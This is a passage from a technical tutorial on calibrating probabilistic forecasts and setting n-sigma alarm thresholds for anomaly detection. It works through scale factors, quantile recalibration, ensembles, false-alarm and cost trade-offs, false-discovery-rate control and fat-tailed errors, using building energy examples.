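Short forecasts are better calibrated. TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated on the traffic series at 10 seconds ahead. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six data sets and found average calibration errors close to or below 5 percentage points on five of the data sets, better than ARIMA and a neural baseline. But all the models became overconfident when they had to feed their own forecasts back in to reach long horizons. TimesFM-3 produces the whole horizon in one pass, so it may avoid this. A detector that compares each reading with a forecast for the next hour depends mainly on short-range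 calibration, while one that forecasts a whole day needs its calibration checked at every hour of the forecast.

### One scale factor

The simplest correction is to multiply every σ by the same number s. The NLL is lowest when the rescaled z² averages 1, so the best s is the square root of the mean z². With a mean z² of 1.56, s is √1.56 ≈ 1.25, so the σ at 2 p.m. rises from 20 to 25 kW and the σ at 3 a.m. from 5 to 6.25 kW. If the errors are Gaussian, the share of errors within 1σ rises from 57.6% to 68.3%.

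With eight weeks of data, the factor has a standard error of only about 2%, but it is sensitive to faults. The single 1,000 kW reading would raise it from a correct value of 1 to 1.21. Using √(median z²/0.455) instead avoids this but assumes Gaussian errors. If the errors are Laplace and σ is already correct, it gives 0.73 and shrinks σ by 27%. If the two estimates differ a lot, the extreme readings should be checked before choosing either.

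A scale factor can't fix a bias in μ, an error that differs between hours, or a wrong distribution shape. Adler and colleagues attached several kinds of output layer to the same pretrained models and found that the Gaussian one was consistently underconfident, meaning that its intervals, tested up to 80%, contained too many readings. A Gaussian fitted to fat-tailed errors is also too wide near the centre, but it is too narrow further out. For Laplace errors, its 80% interval contains 84% of readings, while 1.4% lie beyond 3σ. Shrinking σ to correct the 80% interval would raise the false alarm rate of a three-sigma rule even further.

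### Factors by group

If the checks by hour fail, each hour can have its own correction factor. In the example with the wrong σ at both hours, the factors are √0.25 = 0.5 for 3 a.m. and √3.43 = 1.85 for 2 p.m., which restore σ to 5 and 20 kW. With 56 readings per hour, each factor has a standard error of 9%, so separate factors are worthwhile only if the errors they remove are clearly larger than that. Each forecast horizon can also have its own factor.

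Correcting the standard deviations by group leaves a jump at each boundary and misses differences inside a group, such as between mild and hot afternoons. A finer alternative is to fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the squared residuals. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (Potter, Moran and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find signals in noisy spacecraft measurements.

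For a building, one would compute ln z² for each held-out reading, smooth it over hour and temperature, add 1.27, exponentiate to get s², and take the square root. The 1.27 is needed because ln z² averages −1.27 when the Gaussian σ is correct. Without it, σ would be 1.9 times too small. A residual close to zero has a large negative logarithm, so Potter and colleagues add a small fraction of the current variance estimate before taking the logarithm.

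### Quantile recalibration

A scale factor keeps the Gaussian shape. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a repair that also corrects the shape:

1. Compute the PIT value u of each held-out reading.
2. For each stated probability p, find R(p), the share of readings with u at or below p.
3. Fit a curve to R that never decreases.
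4. Replace each stated probability p with R(p).

Suppose σ is 20% too small. The stated 90% quantile lies 1.28σ above μ, but only 84.7% of readings fall below it, so R(0.9) = 0.847. The value that 90% of readings fall below is the stated 94.5% quantile. For the n-sigma rule, one replaces z with Φ⁻¹(R(Φ(z))), which turns a z-score of 3 into 2.4. Dividing z by 1.25 would do the same here, but the curve R can also handle skewed or fat-tailed errors.

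Kuleshov and colleagues reported well-calibrated intervals for several kinds of model and better results on time series forecasting. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) compared such corrections, made after training, with penalties that encourage calibration during training. The corrections gave the best calibration, and the penalties offered a good compromise between calibration and sharpness. Dheur and Ben Taieb also showed that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past errors and is explained in a later section.

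*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports more modest gains for forecasting. It fitted the curve on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested it on the later ones, using the 42 data sets with enough windows. The pooled error fell by 37%, the error for separate steps by 19%, and the error by predicted value by 15%. Forecasts that were initially badly calibrated improved most. The error for separate steps did not improve in 38% of the combinations of model and data set.

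When the study instead chose the fitting windows at random, the pooled error fell by 67%. Random windows lie close in time to the test windows, which makes the correction look better than it will be in use. Spreading the fitting weeks over the year, as the default recipe does, causes some of the same problem, so a builder should hold back the most recent weeks for a final check.

#### What a single curve can't fix

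The same curve applies to every hour, so it moves the coverage of all hours in the same direction. In the earlier example, 99.5% of readings at 3 a.m. and 75.5% at 2 p.m. fall below the stated 90% quantile. Raising the level improves coverage in the afternoon but worsens it at night, and lowering it does the reverse.

The study proves that no single curve can bring the average error over separate steps below half the gap between that error and the pooled error, both measured before correction. Here the average error over the two hours is 12.0 points and the pooled error is 2.5, so the limit is 4.7 points. On the Seattle traffic speeds, where coverage errors cancelled between hours, recalibration raised the error for separate steps from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Fitting one curve for each block of hours avoids this, but divides the data further.

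The curve is also unreliable outside the range of probabilities used to fit it. The study fitted curves on the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and applied them to the 1% quantile. Isotonic regression, the usual step-shaped fit, had an error of 10.3 points there, compared with 7.7 points without correction. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, had an error of 3.9 points. Including 1% in the fitted levels reduced the isotonic error to 1.9 points, but that is still almost twice the 1% being estimated, and a three-sigma limit lies much further out, at 0.13% on each side. For a detector with a year of data or less, a scale factor for each block of hours is usually better, and quantile recalibration is best kept for cases with clearly non-Gaussian errors and many held-out readings.

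### Unfamiliar inputs and ensembles

All these checks and corrections use held-out readings that resemble the training data, so they can't show whether σ is right on the building's first day at 40°C. Training with the NLL doesn't determine σ there either, so the network may output the 20 kW typical of warm afternoons even though the forecast could be off by 60 kW.

An ensemble estimates this model uncertainty by training several copies of the network with different random starting weights and a different order of data. Where data are plentiful, the copies learn nearly the same μ. Where data are missing, they tend to extrapolate differently. For M networks with outputs μᵢ and σᵢ, the combined forecast is the mean of the μᵢ, and its variance is

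σ²_total = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the mean of the μᵢ. The first term is the average noise in the data, and the second is the disagreement between the networks. Suppose five networks forecast 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 kW, each with σ = 20 kW. The first term is 400 and the second is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400)/5 = 200, so σ_total = √600 ≈ 24.5 kW.

| Afternoon | Five forecasts (kW) | σ_total | Three-sigma limit | z-score of an extra 100 kW |
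|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 498, 499, 500, 501, 502 | 20.0 kW | ±60 kW | 5.0 |
| Somewhat unusual | 480, 490, 500, 510, 520 | 24.5 kW | ±73 kW | 4.1 |
| First day at 40°C | 440, 470, 500, 530, 560 | 46.9 kW | ±141 kW | 2.1 |

Widening σ on unfamiliar inputs avoids false alarms caused only by model uncertainty, but it can also suppress real ones. In the last column, a failing chiller that adds 100 kW raises an alarm on a familiar afternoon but not on the hottest day of the year, when cooling equipment is most likely to fail. It is therefore better to record the noise and model-uncertainty terms separately. If |z| exceeds n with the noise term alone but not with σ_total, the system can report an unexplained reading under unfamiliar conditions, which someone can check less urgently than an ordinary alarm.

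The networks in an ensemble share the same data and design, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong way and agree closely on a wrong forecast. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and forecasting by the number of networks. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, note that many researchers in their field, the simulation of molecules, regard ensembles as the gold standard, but that ensembles may still need careful correction after training. For the n-sigma rule, this correction means combining the networks first and then fitting the scale factor to z-scores computed with σ_total.

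Wang and colleagues propose a single network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty by outputting the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, instead of one mean and one variance. It was better calibrated than ensembles on molecular forces and about 4.5 times as fast, but they did not test it on time series.

A flexible forecaster can also hide anomalies by predicting them too well. In *Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys*, Muthukrishna, Mandel and colleagues (2021) built two detectors, a neural network and a simple formula with a few adjustable parameters. Both forecast the brightness of exploding stars and similar events, with an uncertainty, and flag deviations from the forecast. The formula detected anomalies better, which they attribute to the network's flexibility. A forecaster that follows a slowly developing fault in a building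 would also produce small z-scores, even with a well-calibrated σ.

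## Choosing n: false alarms against missed anomalies

Once σ is corrected, we still have to choose n. A larger n gives fewer false alarms but more missed anomalies. The right value depends on how many readings the detector checks, how large and how rare the anomalies are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The calculations below assume Gaussian errors that are independent from one hour to the next. Real errors often have fatter tails and come in runs, which later sections cover.

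### False alarms at each n

The z-score of a normal reading follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The false alarm rate of the n-sigma rule is therefore the area of the two tails beyond n,

α(n) = 2Φ(−n).

| n | False alarm rate | Average gap between false alarms | False alarms a year, one hourly series | False alarms a year, 1,000 hourly series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 22 readings (22 hours) | 399 | 399,000 |
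| 3 | 0.27% | 370 readings (15 days) | 24 | 23,700 |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 15,800 readings (1.8 years) | 0.55 | 555 |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 1.7 million readings (199 years) | 0.005 | 5 |

The average gap between false alarms is 1/α(n) readings. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control (the modern form of Shewhart's charts), calls this the in-control average run length. The gaps vary a lot. At n = 3 the average is 370 readings, but half the gaps are shorter than 256 readings, or 11 days, and more than a third are longer than 370.

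Shewhart's three-sigma limits suit short charts better than long streams. The chance of at least one false alarm is 6% on a chart of 24 points, but almost 100% over a year of hourly readings. The guide notes that the three-sigma rule gets less reliable as points accumulate and recommends 20 to 30 points per chart.

The number of false alarms depends on the sampling rate as well as n. At three sigma, a meter read every minute gives about 1,400 false alarms a year, compared with 24 for one read hourly. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors on industrial plant data, starts from this kind of count. One decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, a rate of 1% gives about 29, and three sigma would give about eight.

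It is often easier to start from the number of false alarms someone is willing to check. If the detector judges N readings a year and B false alarms a year are acceptable, then

n = Φ⁻¹(1 − B/(2N)).

For one hourly series, allowing one false alarm a month gives n = 3.2, and allowing one a year gives n = 3.9. For 1,000 hourly series, allowing one false alarm a day in total gives n = 4.1.

One can also set the budget without a formula, by choosing the threshold that flags the desired share of past readings. In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói with autoencoder latent feature*, Germano and Campelo (2026) scored 22,605 bus trips in a Brazilian city by how unusual their GPS traces were. They flagged the top 5%, about 57 trips a day, because an operator could review that many. They had no labelled disruptions to estimate the true anomaly rate from. A threshold set this way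 flags 5% of past trips regardless of how many were anomalous.

A threshold chosen on past data to give a target false-alarm rate can also miss that target later. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) used one stretch of data to choose thresholds for 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts a year per traded security, then kept them fixed for the next stretch. It warns that the actual number of false alerts may differ from the target because the scores are distributed differently in the two stretches.

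### Missed anomalies

Suppose a fault adds δ standard deviations to a reading. The z-score then follows a Gaussian with mean δ instead of 0, still with standard deviation 1. The rule misses the fault when this z-score falls between −n and n, so

miss rate = Φ(n − δ) − Φ(−n − δ).

The last term is the chance that noise pushes the reading past the opposite limit, which is negligible for any fault worth detecting. With δ = 4 and n = 3, the miss rate is Φ(−1) − Φ(−7) ≈ 16%.

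| n | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

A 4σ fault is an extra 20 kW at 3 a.m. and an extra 80 kW at 2 p.m., when the predicted standard deviation is four times larger. The rule catches a fault exactly as large as the limit half the time, because noise is as likely to push the reading back inside the limit as further out. Catching 98% of faults of a given size requires a limit about two standard deviations below that size.

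When a fault lasts, the rule has several chances to flag it, and the average number of readings up to the first flag is one divided by the chance of a flag on each reading. For a 4σ fault, this is 1.2 readings at n = 3, 2 at n = 4 and 6.3 at n = 5. For a 2σ fault, it is 6.3, 44 and 741 readings at the same thresholds. A motor fault that adds 30 kW at 2 p.m. is a 1.5σ shift, and noise carries it past 3σ on about one afternoon in 15. These figures hold only if the forecast doesn't adjust to the fault, as a one-step forecast may.

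### The trade-off as a curve

The chart below shows how the miss rate for a fault that adds 80 kW at 2 p.m. varies with n and the number of false alarms a year. Miss rates are rounded to the nearest 10%. Forecaster A has a σ of 20 kW at that hour, so the fault is 4σ. Forecaster B is more accurate, with a correct σ of 16 kW, so the same fault is 5σ.

```
Miss rate
 80% |                                                    A
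 70% |                                            A
 60% |
 50% |                                    A               B
 40% |
 30% |                            A               B
 20% |                    A               B
 10% |            A               B
  0% |    AB      B       B
     +----------------------------------------------------------
n         2       2.5     3       3.5     4       4.5     5
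alarms    399     109     24      4.1     0.55    0.06    0.005
```

For a given forecaster, raising n reduces false alarms but increases misses. Changing the forecaster can improve this trade-off. At n = 3, A and B both raise 24 false alarms a year, but A misses 16% of these faults, while B, whose σ is 20% smaller, misses 2%. At n = 4, B also misses 16% but raises 0.55 false alarms a year, about 1/43 as many as A at n = 3.

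A fair comparison of forecasters uses the false alarm rate they will run at. The AUROC, a common summary, is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but an n-sigma detector operates only at rates below about 1%. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, show that detectors with equal AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find, because that share depends on performance at very low false alarm rates.

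### What a wrong σ does

If the predicted σ is k times the true one, the rule behaves as if someone had chosen kn instead of n.

| Predicted σ | n = 3 acts as | False alarms a year | Misses of a true 4σ fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too small | 2.4 | 144 | 5% |
| Correct | 3 | 24 | 16% |
| 25% too large | 3.75 | 1.5 | 40% |

An error in σ changes the false alarm rate by a larger factor when n is larger, because the Gaussian tail falls proportionally faster further out. A σ that is 20% too small multiplies the rate by 2.4 at n = 2, by 6 at n = 3, by 22 at n = 4 and by 110 at n = 5. A σ that is 2% too small, which is one standard error for a scale factor fitted to eight weeks of data, raises the rate by 22% at n = 3 and 67% at n = 5.

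Particle physicists face the same problem with their usual 5σ threshold for a discovery. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if the dominant errors are twice as large as the experimenters believed, a 5σ effect is really 2.5σ, and the chance of seeing it without any new physics is about 20,000 times higher. He adds that statisticians doubt whether any distribution describes reality that far into the tails.

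If the predicted σ is wrong by the same factor k at every hour, the error only moves the detector to a different point on the curve of false alarms against missed anomalies. Dividing n by k corrects this, so a builder who sets n from the number of alarms on held-out data makes the correction without noticing the error. If the factor differs between hours, no single n corrects it at every hour. The forecaster in the previous section predicts a σ of 10 kW at 3 a.m., when the true σ is 5 kW, and 10.8 kW at 2 p.m., when the true σ is 20 kW. With n = 3, the threshold at 3 a.m. is 6 true standard deviations, and the detector misses 98% of 4σ faults. At 2 p.m. the threshold is only 1.6 true standard deviations, and the detector flags 38 normal readings a year at that hour alone.

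In the bus data, some lines had higher anomaly scores every day, so most alarms from a single threshold for all trips fell on those lines. On the worst day, when the GPS feed delivered far less data than usual, this threshold flagged 5.7% of trips, barely more than on an average day. Germano and Campelo then subtracted the line's average score from each trip's score, divided by the line's standard deviation, and flagged values above 1.645. This flagged 29.3% of trips on that day and 6.1% overall. No change to the model that produced the scores helped as much. However, the problem that day was a known data fault, and they report no confirmed case in which the score detected a real service disruption.

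### When anomalies are rare

Most readings are normal, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Let π be the share of readings that are anomalous. The precision, the share of flags that are real, is

precision = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π)α(n)].

Suppose one hour in 1,000 is anomalous, about nine hours a year, and each anomaly is a 4σ shift. At n = 3 the rule catches 7.4 of those hours and raises 23.6 false alarms a year, so 24% of its flags are real. At n = 4 it catches 4.4 hours and raises 0.55 false alarms, so 89% of its flags are real.

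| n | Precision, 1 hour in 100 anomalous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 97% |

The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. The odds that a flag is real equal the prior odds of an anomaly, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − miss rate)/α(n). *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence. At n = 3 and δ = 4 the ratio is 312, yet with prior odds of 1 to 999, about three flags in four are still false.

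A precision figure can't be interpreted without knowing what share of the data is anomalous, and that share is usually a guess. A wrong guess changes precision least at large n, but the high precision there depends on the forecast errors having a Gaussian tail, which a year of data can't confirm.

### Setting n from costs

If we can quantify the losses from both mistakes, we can calculate the best n. Let C_f be the loss from a false alarm and C_m the loss from missing an anomalous reading, with π and δ as before. Assume that anomalies only raise the reading, so the rule needs only an upper limit.

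For a reading with z-score z, flagging is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of staying silent is larger:

π · φ(z − δ) · C_m > (1 − π) · φ(z) · C_f.

Here φ(z − δ) is the density of the z-score under a fault and φ(z) its density in normal operation. Their ratio is exp(δz − δ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

δz − δ²/2 > ln[(1 − π)C_f/(πC_m)],

and solving for z gives the threshold

n = δ/2 + ln[(1 − π)C_f/(πC_m)]/δ.

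The first term is the midpoint between a normal reading and a faulty one. The second raises the threshold when anomalies are rare or false alarms are harmful, and lowers it when misses are harmful. With δ = 4, π = 0.001 and a miss 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, n = 2 + ln(9.99)/4 ≈ 2.6.

The table gives the yearly cost for several one-sided limits, in units of one false alarm.

| n | False alarms | Missed hours | Total cost |
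|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 199 | 0.20 | 219 |
| 2.6 | 41 | 0.71 | 112 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.4 | 151 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 438 |

At the best limit, only one flag in six is real. A reading exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of being an anomaly, but checking it is still worthwhile because a check costs a hundredth as much as a miss. If misses and false alarms cost the same, n rises to 3.7, and if a miss costs 1,000 times as much, n falls to 2.0. A tenfold error in either the cost ratio or π moves n by only 0.58, so rough estimates are good enough. If faults are equally likely to raise or lower the reading, half of π applies to each side, which adds ln(2)/δ to n and gives a two-sided limit of about 2.75.

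δ is hard to set because nobody knows the size of the next fault, and the same fault gives a different δ at different hours. An extra 40 kW is 8σ at 3 a.m., where the formula gives n = 4.3, and 2σ at 2 p.m., where it gives n = 2.2. The night limit is higher because a 40 kW fault would normally push the reading to around 8σ, so a reading at 3.5σ is more likely to be noise than that fault. Lyons gives an example of the same effect, in which a theory without new physics predicts 10 events, a theory with it predicts 100, and 31 are observed. This is a 5.3σ excess over 10, yet the data favour the theory that predicts 10 by a factor of about 100 million. For faults of unknown size, a constant n is safer, with δ set to the smallest fault worth finding.

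Lyons also argues against one threshold for every search in physics. To provoke discussion, he suggested 3σ for effects that established theory already predicts, 5σ for the Higgs boson, 7σ for supersymmetry, and more than 8σ for neutrinos faster than light. His reasons correspond to terms in the formula, since a surprising effect has a small π and a false claim about an important effect has a high C_f. He also allows for poorly known errors and for the number of places searched.

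Some detectors output the probability of an anomaly instead of a z-score, and here it is easy to count rarity twice. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) takes a false alert that costs one minute, a missed intrusion that costs ten minutes of downtime, and one incident per 100 events. It sets the threshold at

0.99 × 1/(0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.91.

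The 0.91 cutoff is right for a probability computed as if intrusions and normal events were equally common. A probability that already includes the 1% base rate needs a cutoff of 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.09, and using 0.91 with it would suppress most of the alerts worth raising.

### Many readings at once

A large installation has more chances for a false alarm. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, considers an orbital data centre with 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, which makes 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting false alarms to one every ten days requires a false alarm rate of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per test, or n = 6.79. If each channel is tested ten times a second, n rises to 7.11.

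The limit grows slowly with the number of tests because the Gaussian tail falls so fast. A single hourly series needs n = 2.9 for one false alarm in ten days, and the orbital data centre, with 360 million times as many tests, needs n = 6.79 for the same rate. But the higher limit misses more faults, including 99.7% of 4σ faults and 11% of 8σ faults. Turyshev notes that such limits can hide slowly developing faults. He recommends fixed hard limits for immediate safety and, for everything else, combining evidence over time, across sensors and across similar units.

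The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% takes n = 4.5 for one hourly series and n = 5.8 for 1,000. The correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes how physicists avoid this when they search hundreds of data sets for new particles. They run the whole search on simulated data with no signal and count how often it finds something. The equivalent for buildings is to run the detector on held-out normal weeks from all the buildings together.

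Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, because a chance excess could also have appeared elsewhere in the search. The ATLAS experiment's Higgs signal was 5.9σ at the mass where it was strongest, but 5.1σ after allowing for the range of masses searched. That allowance made the probability of such a strong excess arising by chance about 90 times higher. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the 5σ convention itself began mainly as a crude allowance for many simultaneous trials.

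Deciding what counts as "elsewhere" takes judgement. Grosso and colleagues note that a 3σ fluctuation may impress the student who ran one analysis but mean nothing to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. For alarms, the natural choice is to count all the readings whose alarms reach the same person. A facilities manager with one building gets one false alarm a year at n = 3.9, while a control room with 1,000 buildings needs n = 5.3 to get only one.

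Related series can also help separate anomalies from false alarms. In *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, Hyndman and Frazier (2026) tested 29,240 French mortality rates from 172 series, one for each age and sex, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Chance alone could produce about 292 flags, so they kept a flag only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. The 309 remaining flags fell in years of war, cholera, influenza or political violence, which affect many ages at once. Similarly, a building's monitoring system could raise an alarm only when several meters deviate together. This allows a smaller n on each meter, but it misses faults that affect only one.

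### Controlling the share of false flags

The person who answers the alarms may care less about how many normal readings the rule flags than about how many trips are wasted. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false flags among all flags, counted as zero when there are none. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe it as roughly the wasted share of the investigation effort. The standard method for keeping it below a target q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of m readings:

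1. Convert each z-score to a p-value, p = 2Φ(−|z|), the chance that a normal reading would lie at least as far from its forecast.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
4. Flag the k readings with the smallest p-values.

The threshold adapts to the batch. Suppose 1,000 buildings report at 3 a.m. and q is 10%. If only one building stands out, it needs |z| above 3.9. If ten stand out, the threshold falls to 3.3, and if 50 do, it falls to 2.8. The procedure allows more false flags when it also finds more real anomalies.

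If the p-values are valid and either independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, the FDR is at most q times the share of normal readings in the batch. This bound still allows many false alarms when anomalies are rare. In a batch with no anomalies, every flag is false, and with independent errors the procedure raises at least one flag with probability q. For 1,000 healthy buildings tested every hour at q = 10%, that means false alarms in about 876 hours a year, more than the 555 false alarms of a fixed 4σ limit. The bound still holds because the other 90% of hours have no flags and count as zero in the average.

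A p-value can also be computed without a Gaussian, by ranking a reading's score among the scores of held-out normal readings, as conformal methods do. But with m held-out readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). With 1,000 held-out readings, 1,000 test readings and q = 10%, the procedure flags either no readings or at least ten. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that if a batch contains five anomalies, the procedure finds on average at most 3% of them, however good the detector. Gaussian p-values have no such minimum, but they depend on σ and on the shape of the tail.

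#### Deciding as each reading arrives

Benjamini–Hochberg needs the whole batch, but a single meter delivers one reading at a time. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that set a new threshold αₜ for each reading's p-value. A rule called LORD divides the sum of all thresholds so far by the number of flags, or by one before the first flag, and keeps the result at or below q.

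Each flag therefore lets the rule loosen its later thresholds, while a long spell without flags tightens them. With q = 10%, the p-value thresholds over a year without flags can add up to at most 0.1, so the average threshold corresponds to a limit of about 4.4σ. Over ten years without flags, that limit is 4.9σ. It keeps rising until the detector can hardly flag anything, which statisticians call alpha-death. In simulations, standard online rules found almost no anomalies when anomalies were very rare.

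Rebjock and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the weight of every past flag and threshold by a discount factor d at each new reading, and by adding a small constant η to the number of flags. The p-value threshold then never falls below qη(1 − d). With q = 0.1, η = 0.1 and d = 0.99, the floor is 0.0001, so the limit is never higher than 3.9σ and a healthy hourly series has about one false alarm a year. In simulations, the modified method still detected rare anomalies, but its precision fell as anomalies got rarer.

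On artificial data, fixed thresholds and the rules with fading memory gave similar curves of precision against detection rate. The advantage of the rules is that the user can set a target before seeing any labelled anomalies. On real server data, where 4.2% of time steps were anomalous, the p-values came from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of recent readings. None of the rules met its ordinary FDR target very precisely, although they came closer to the target for FDR with fading memory. Forecast errors that come in runs weaken the guarantee further, unless the rule delays the extra allowance for false alarms that each flag adds.

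For one building, a fixed n chosen from an alarm budget is simpler than Benjamini–Hochberg and about as good. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for a large portfolio in which several buildings usually have anomalies at once.

### z-score or negative log-likelihood

Flagging readings whose Gaussian NLL exceeds a limit is not an n-sigma rule, even though the forecaster trains on that NLL. Without its constant term, the NLL is ln σ + z²/2, so it rises with σ as well as with |z|.

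At 3 a.m., a reading 3σ from the forecast has a score of ln 5 + 4.5 = 6.11. At 2 p.m., where ln 20 = 3.00, a reading reaches the same score when z²/2 = 3.11, at about 2.5σ. A threshold of 6.11 therefore gives a false alarm rate of 0.27% at night and 1.3% in the afternoon. When σ is above 450 kW, as it could be all day for a factory in the same system as an office, ln σ alone exceeds 6.11, and the rule flags every reading, including those that match the forecast exactly.

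Unit8's *NLL Gaussian Scorer*, part of the open-source forecasting library Darts, computes the negative log-likelihood from the mean and standard deviation of sampled forecasts. Subtracting ln σ from this score lets users apply one limit to hours or buildings with different σ.

Hyndman and Frazier also use the NLL, which they call surprisal, but they apply the threshold to the probability of a surprisal at least as large as the observed one. This is the formal definition of an anomaly from the first section, and for a Gaussian it becomes the n-sigma rule. They warn that a probability estimated from surprisals pooled over different inputs is only an average over those inputs, so a reading may look unusual merely because its hour is noisy. This problem disappears if the score depends only on the standardized residual and that residual has the same distribution for every input.

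A plain limit on the NLL does suit anomalies that are equally likely to take any value, such as readings from a faulty meter that can report anything from 0 to 1,000 kW. The density of a faulty reading is then constant, so the cost calculation above gives a limit on f(y) alone, which is a limit on the NLL. With π = 0.001 and a miss costing 100 times a false alarm, the best limits are 3.7σ at 3 a.m. and 3.3σ at 2 p.m. The afternoon limit is lower because a random reading is more likely to land within the band when the band is wide.

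A density-based score also finds anomalies that aren't far from the mean. Hyndman and Frazier simulated data with two clusters, centred at −4 and 4, and placed ten anomalies in the gap between them. Scores based on density found 87% to 96% of these anomalies, while a rule based on distance from the median found none. A building's load has a similar gap if it is near 400 kW when the chiller is off and near 500 kW when it is on. A reading of 450 kW then suggests a fault, but a Gaussian forecast centred on 450 kW gives it a z-score of zero and the lowest NLL of any reading. To flag that reading, the forecaster would have to output a distribution with two peaks.

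## When forecast errors are not Gaussian

The false alarm rates in the previous section assume Gaussian errors. Forecast errors often have fatter tails, which makes those rates wrong even if μ and σ are exactly right. The discrepancy is negligible at n = 2 but very large at n = 5.

### How far the Gaussian table can mislead

The Student-t distribution is a common model for fat tails. Its density is proportional to (1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where the degrees of freedom ν control how fast the tails fall. The distribution is almost Gaussian when ν is large, and extreme values become more common as ν decreases. The table uses a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, rescaled to have standard deviation σ, and a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation.

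| n | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 4 | Student-t relative to Gaussian | Student-t false alarms a year, hourly series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 1.04 times | 415 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 4.9 times | 116 |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 0.35% | 0.48% | 76 times | 42 |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 0.085% | 0.21% | 3,700 times | 18 |

Here, Student-t errors are easier to detect from coverage at 1σ than at 2σ. They fall within 1σ 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Gaussian errors, and eight weeks of hourly data show this difference clearly. At 2σ, the two distributions have almost exactly the same coverage.

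Matching the 24 false alarms a year that Gaussian errors give at n = 3 requires n = 4.7 for these errors. At n = 4.7 the rule misses 80% of 4σ faults, compared with 16% for Gaussian errors at n = 3. Keeping n = 3 lowers the miss rate to 12% but produces 116 false alarms a year.

Fat tails can also be a symptom of a σ that ignores an input. Suppose the afternoon errors are Gaussian, with σ = 15 kW on nine afternoons in ten and 44 kW on the tenth, when broken cloud makes cooling erratic. A forecaster that can't tell the two apart correctly predicts σ = 20 kW, but 1.8% of its errors exceed 3σ, or 60 kW. It would need a limit of 98 kW on every afternoon to bring that rate down to the Gaussian 0.27%. If the forecaster learns to recognize the cloud, the 3σ limits become 45 kW on calm afternoons and 133 kW on erratic ones. It is therefore worth looking for a missing input before changing the distribution.

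### Bounds that hold for any shape

Chebyshev's inequality, which Shewhart cited for his three-sigma limits, holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. If σ is right, z² averages 1. Each reading beyond 3σ has a z² above 9, so at most one reading in nine, or 11.1%, can lie there. In general, the share beyond nσ is at most 1/n².

Vysochanskij and Petunin proved a tighter bound in 1980 for distributions with a single peak. For n above about 1.63, at most 4/(9n²) of values fall more than n standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.9% at 3σ.

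| Assumption about the errors | Largest rate beyond 3σ | n for 24 false alarms a year | n for one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.3% | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Any single-peaked shape | 4.9% | 12.8 | 62 |
| Any shape | 11.1% | 19.2 | 94 |

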